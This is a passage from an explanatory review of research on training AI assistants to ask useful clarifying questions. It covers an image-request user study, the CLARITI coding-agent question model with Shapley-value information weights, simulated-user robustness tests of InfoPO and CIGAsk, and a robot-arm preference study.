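M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people, comparing the untrained assistant with the one trained on patient users. In each of six rounds, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The program generated the image only at the end. Participants used each assistant for three rounds and didn't know in advance how many questions would be worth answering.

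The program measured success by comparing numerical representations of the texts and images. The last two rows of the table show how much closer the result was to the target after the conversation than after the participant's first request.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
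| Gain in similarity to the reference description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The gains in similarity were about twice as large with the trained assistant, although people answered fewer questions. When people answered at most one question, the assistants did not differ significantly, which again suggests that the benefit came from the conversation. The study did not measure whether people were more satisfied with their images.

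The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and so were broader in scope. The untrained assistant asked questions like "What color are the lanterns?", while the trained one often asked what the background or foreground should include. These questions are almost generic. No information bonus had encouraged them, but the simulated user may have. It was instructed to refuse open-ended questions and give one detail at a time, but in an audit, 31% of its answers to the trained assistant revealed two or more hidden details.

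Broad questions worked well in this study because participants could look at the photograph and describe what they saw. Someone with only a vague idea of the image they want might find "What should be included in the background?" much harder to answer than a question about the colour of the lanterns.

People also stopped sooner with the trained assistant. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. The longer questions may also have tired them. The simulated user could not show either effect because the program set its limit before the conversation began, so training did not penalize the assistant for tedious questions.

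### Users who do not know the answer

A person who reports a software fault may be able to copy an error message without knowing which part of the program caused it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing facts affect a coding agent's success and which of those facts users can supply. They then trained a model, CLARITI, to ask for facts that meet both conditions.

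The experiment used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check each repair. GPT-5 rewrote the problem reports to leave out some of six kinds of information, such as error messages, software versions or the expected behaviour. A coding agent solved 23.7% of the problems when given 700 of these shortened reports, compared with 43.8% when given the full reports.

To estimate how much each kind of information matters, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the things that contributed to it. The value of an item is its average contribution over every order in which the items could be added. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither the error message nor the software version, 30% with the error message alone, 20% with the version alone, and 50% with both. Then

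- error message: 10 points if added first, 30 if added second, so its value is 20 points
- software version: 0 points if added first, 20 if added second, so its value is 10 points

The two values add up to the full 30-point improvement. The version is useless alone, but it gets some credit because it makes the error message more useful.

In the study, three statistical models predicted the agent's success from the kinds of information each report contained, and the researchers averaged the size of each kind's contribution to the predictions. Scaled to add up to 1, the results were:

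| Kind of information | Weight |
|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 |
| How to implement the repair | 0.184 |
| Software version and environment | 0.163 |
| Steps to reproduce the fault | 0.143 |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 |
| External references | 0.065 |

These weights are uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues call the order a trend. The statistical models were right more than 80% of the time, compared with the paper's baseline of 52%. But if the agent solved only 23.7% of the problems, always predicting failure would be right 76.3% of the time, so the kinds of information seem to explain only a little of what decides success.

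The paper also argues that the facts people most often leave out are not the ones that matter most. Its text says expected behaviour is missing from 65% of underspecified reports and error information from 33%, but its table reverses these figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most commonly missing and the most important.

### What a bit is worth

As in the earlier chart example, a reward should not count every bit equally. Suppose a user could have any of 16 equally common software versions, and the fault is equally likely to be a crash or a wrong result. Asking for the version yields 4 bits and asking about the fault yields 1 bit, so an entropy reward is four times as large for the version question. But by the rough weights above, error information matters about twice as much as the version.

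The weights can't fully replace information gain because they are averages for whole categories. A question about the version gets the same weight whether the version caused the fault or is irrelevant to it. The weights also don't reflect how much the reply reveals. A reward based on the likelihood of the correct repair, instead of a full description of the problem, would partly account for both, if the scorer could identify which facts make that repair more likely.

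CLARITI's reward contains no measure of information gain. It averages four scores for a set of questions:

reward = ¼ × (share not already answered in the report + share that are specific and not repetitive + share the user can answer + average weight of the information requested)

If more than half of the questions fail either of the first two tests, the later scores are zero. This prevents the model from earning credit for asking users what they have already said, which they can always answer.

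A question counts as answerable if the full report contains the answer and the shortened one does not. GPT-5's answerable questions tended to ask for things a user could copy or observe, such as a stack trace (a record of where a program failed). Its unanswerable questions tended to ask about internal workings, such as the order in which components run. The full report only approximates what a user could answer, because a real user might be able to run a command and report a result that the full report never mentioned.

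An information bonus should also give little credit to unanswerable questions, because the answer "I don't know" reveals almost nothing about what the user wants. But this works only if the simulated user answers that way when it lacks the information. A simulated user with a complete description of the solution could train a model to ask for facts that real users do not have.

### Fewer questions for the same success

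Vijayvargiya and colleagues used group-relative training to train an 8-billion-parameter model with this reward, on software projects that were not in the test. The model asks all its questions at once, before the coding agent starts work. In the test, a simulated user answered the questions using the full report on each of 250 problems. The table includes versions of CLARITI trained without one part of the reward.

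| Questions written by | Problems solved | Questions | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | not applicable |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| CLARITI without the information weights | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| Nobody, with the full report | 41.6% | 0 | not applicable |

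CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5, and the two differed in success by only three problems, so the reduction in questions is the clearer result. CLARITI asked for error information in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. However, users could answer only 37% of CLARITI's questions, about the same share as for GPT-5.

The drop to 24.4% without the answerability score is hard to explain. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute it to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's instructions. But GPT-5 asked about twice as many unanswerable questions per problem (3.2 compared with 1.6, from multiplying the averages in the table) and did far better. The version without the information weights also solved 7.6 points more, though it asked almost the same number of answerable questions (about 0.86 per problem compared with 0.85). The content of the questions, or chance,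 must account for some of the difference.

### Changing the simulated user

InfoPO and CIGAsk use an information bonus, and their designers tested them with different simulated users. Kong and colleagues trained InfoPO with GPT-4o-mini as the user. They then tested the 7-billion-parameter policy with the same user, with a version of that user given stricter instructions to avoid mistakes, and with the stronger GPT-4.1.

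| Simulated user in the test | UserGym | ColBench | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.173 |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter instructions | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.558 | 0.502 | 0.215 |

InfoPO's scores did not depend on the exact user it had trained with. But both replacement users were more reliable than the original, so the test doesn't show how InfoPO performs with confused, evasive or impatient users. On τ²-Bench, where users must carry out some of the steps, a better user also makes the task easier. Changing the user to GPT-4.1 raised InfoPO's score there by 4.2 points, more than its lead over the best competing method. Kong and colleagues did not report the competing methods' scores with the new users, so InfoPO's lead might have grown or disappeared.

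Li and colleagues report that CIGAsk's main result also holds when an open model about the size of the policy simulates the user instead of GPT-4o. Using the open model makes the method cheaper, but this experiment does not test noisy or human replies.

### Choosing questions by information gain for people

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people answer questions chosen by information gain. A program showed each person two movements of a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee and asked which one they preferred. It chose the two movements for which the person's answer would give the most information about how much they cared about each of several features, such as the mug's distance from a laptop. The researchers did not train a language model to write the questions.

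The program's starting belief came from earlier demonstrations, in which the teacher had neglected one feature. A standard program treats this neglect as evidence about what the person wants, and must use its first questions to correct the mistake. Merker and colleagues made the belief about the neglected feature completely uncertain, so that the same information-gain rule would focus the questions on that feature. In half of the conditions, they also told people which feature the robot was unsure about.

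After ten questions, both changes had significantly improved how well the robot learned the intended preferences, and they worked better together. All four conditions chose questions by information gain, so the study did not compare this rule with others. Its results with real people show how much the rule depends on the starting belief, as in the earlier audit example.

The explanations made the questions easier to answer, and participants reported a lower workload. But one participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. In simulations with a single neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest. A narrowly targeted question can have the same weakness when the user's preferences involve a trade-off.

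### People and models trained with an information bonus

Some people have used systems trained with an information bonus. Hu and colleagues ran a live test that compared rewards with and without information gain. Its users had their own problems to solve, but they chose from labels instead of answering written questions. People did answer questions from Nous and from Yang and colleagues' system, but those tests were small and did not isolate the bonus's effect.

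A direct test would give people two versions of the same language model, trained identically except for the information bonus. Participants would need to bring their own requests, unlike in the studies of Nous, the image assistant and the robot arm, where researchers told people what to aim for. The test would need to record task success and how often participants give up, cannot answer, or agree with a wrong suggestion.
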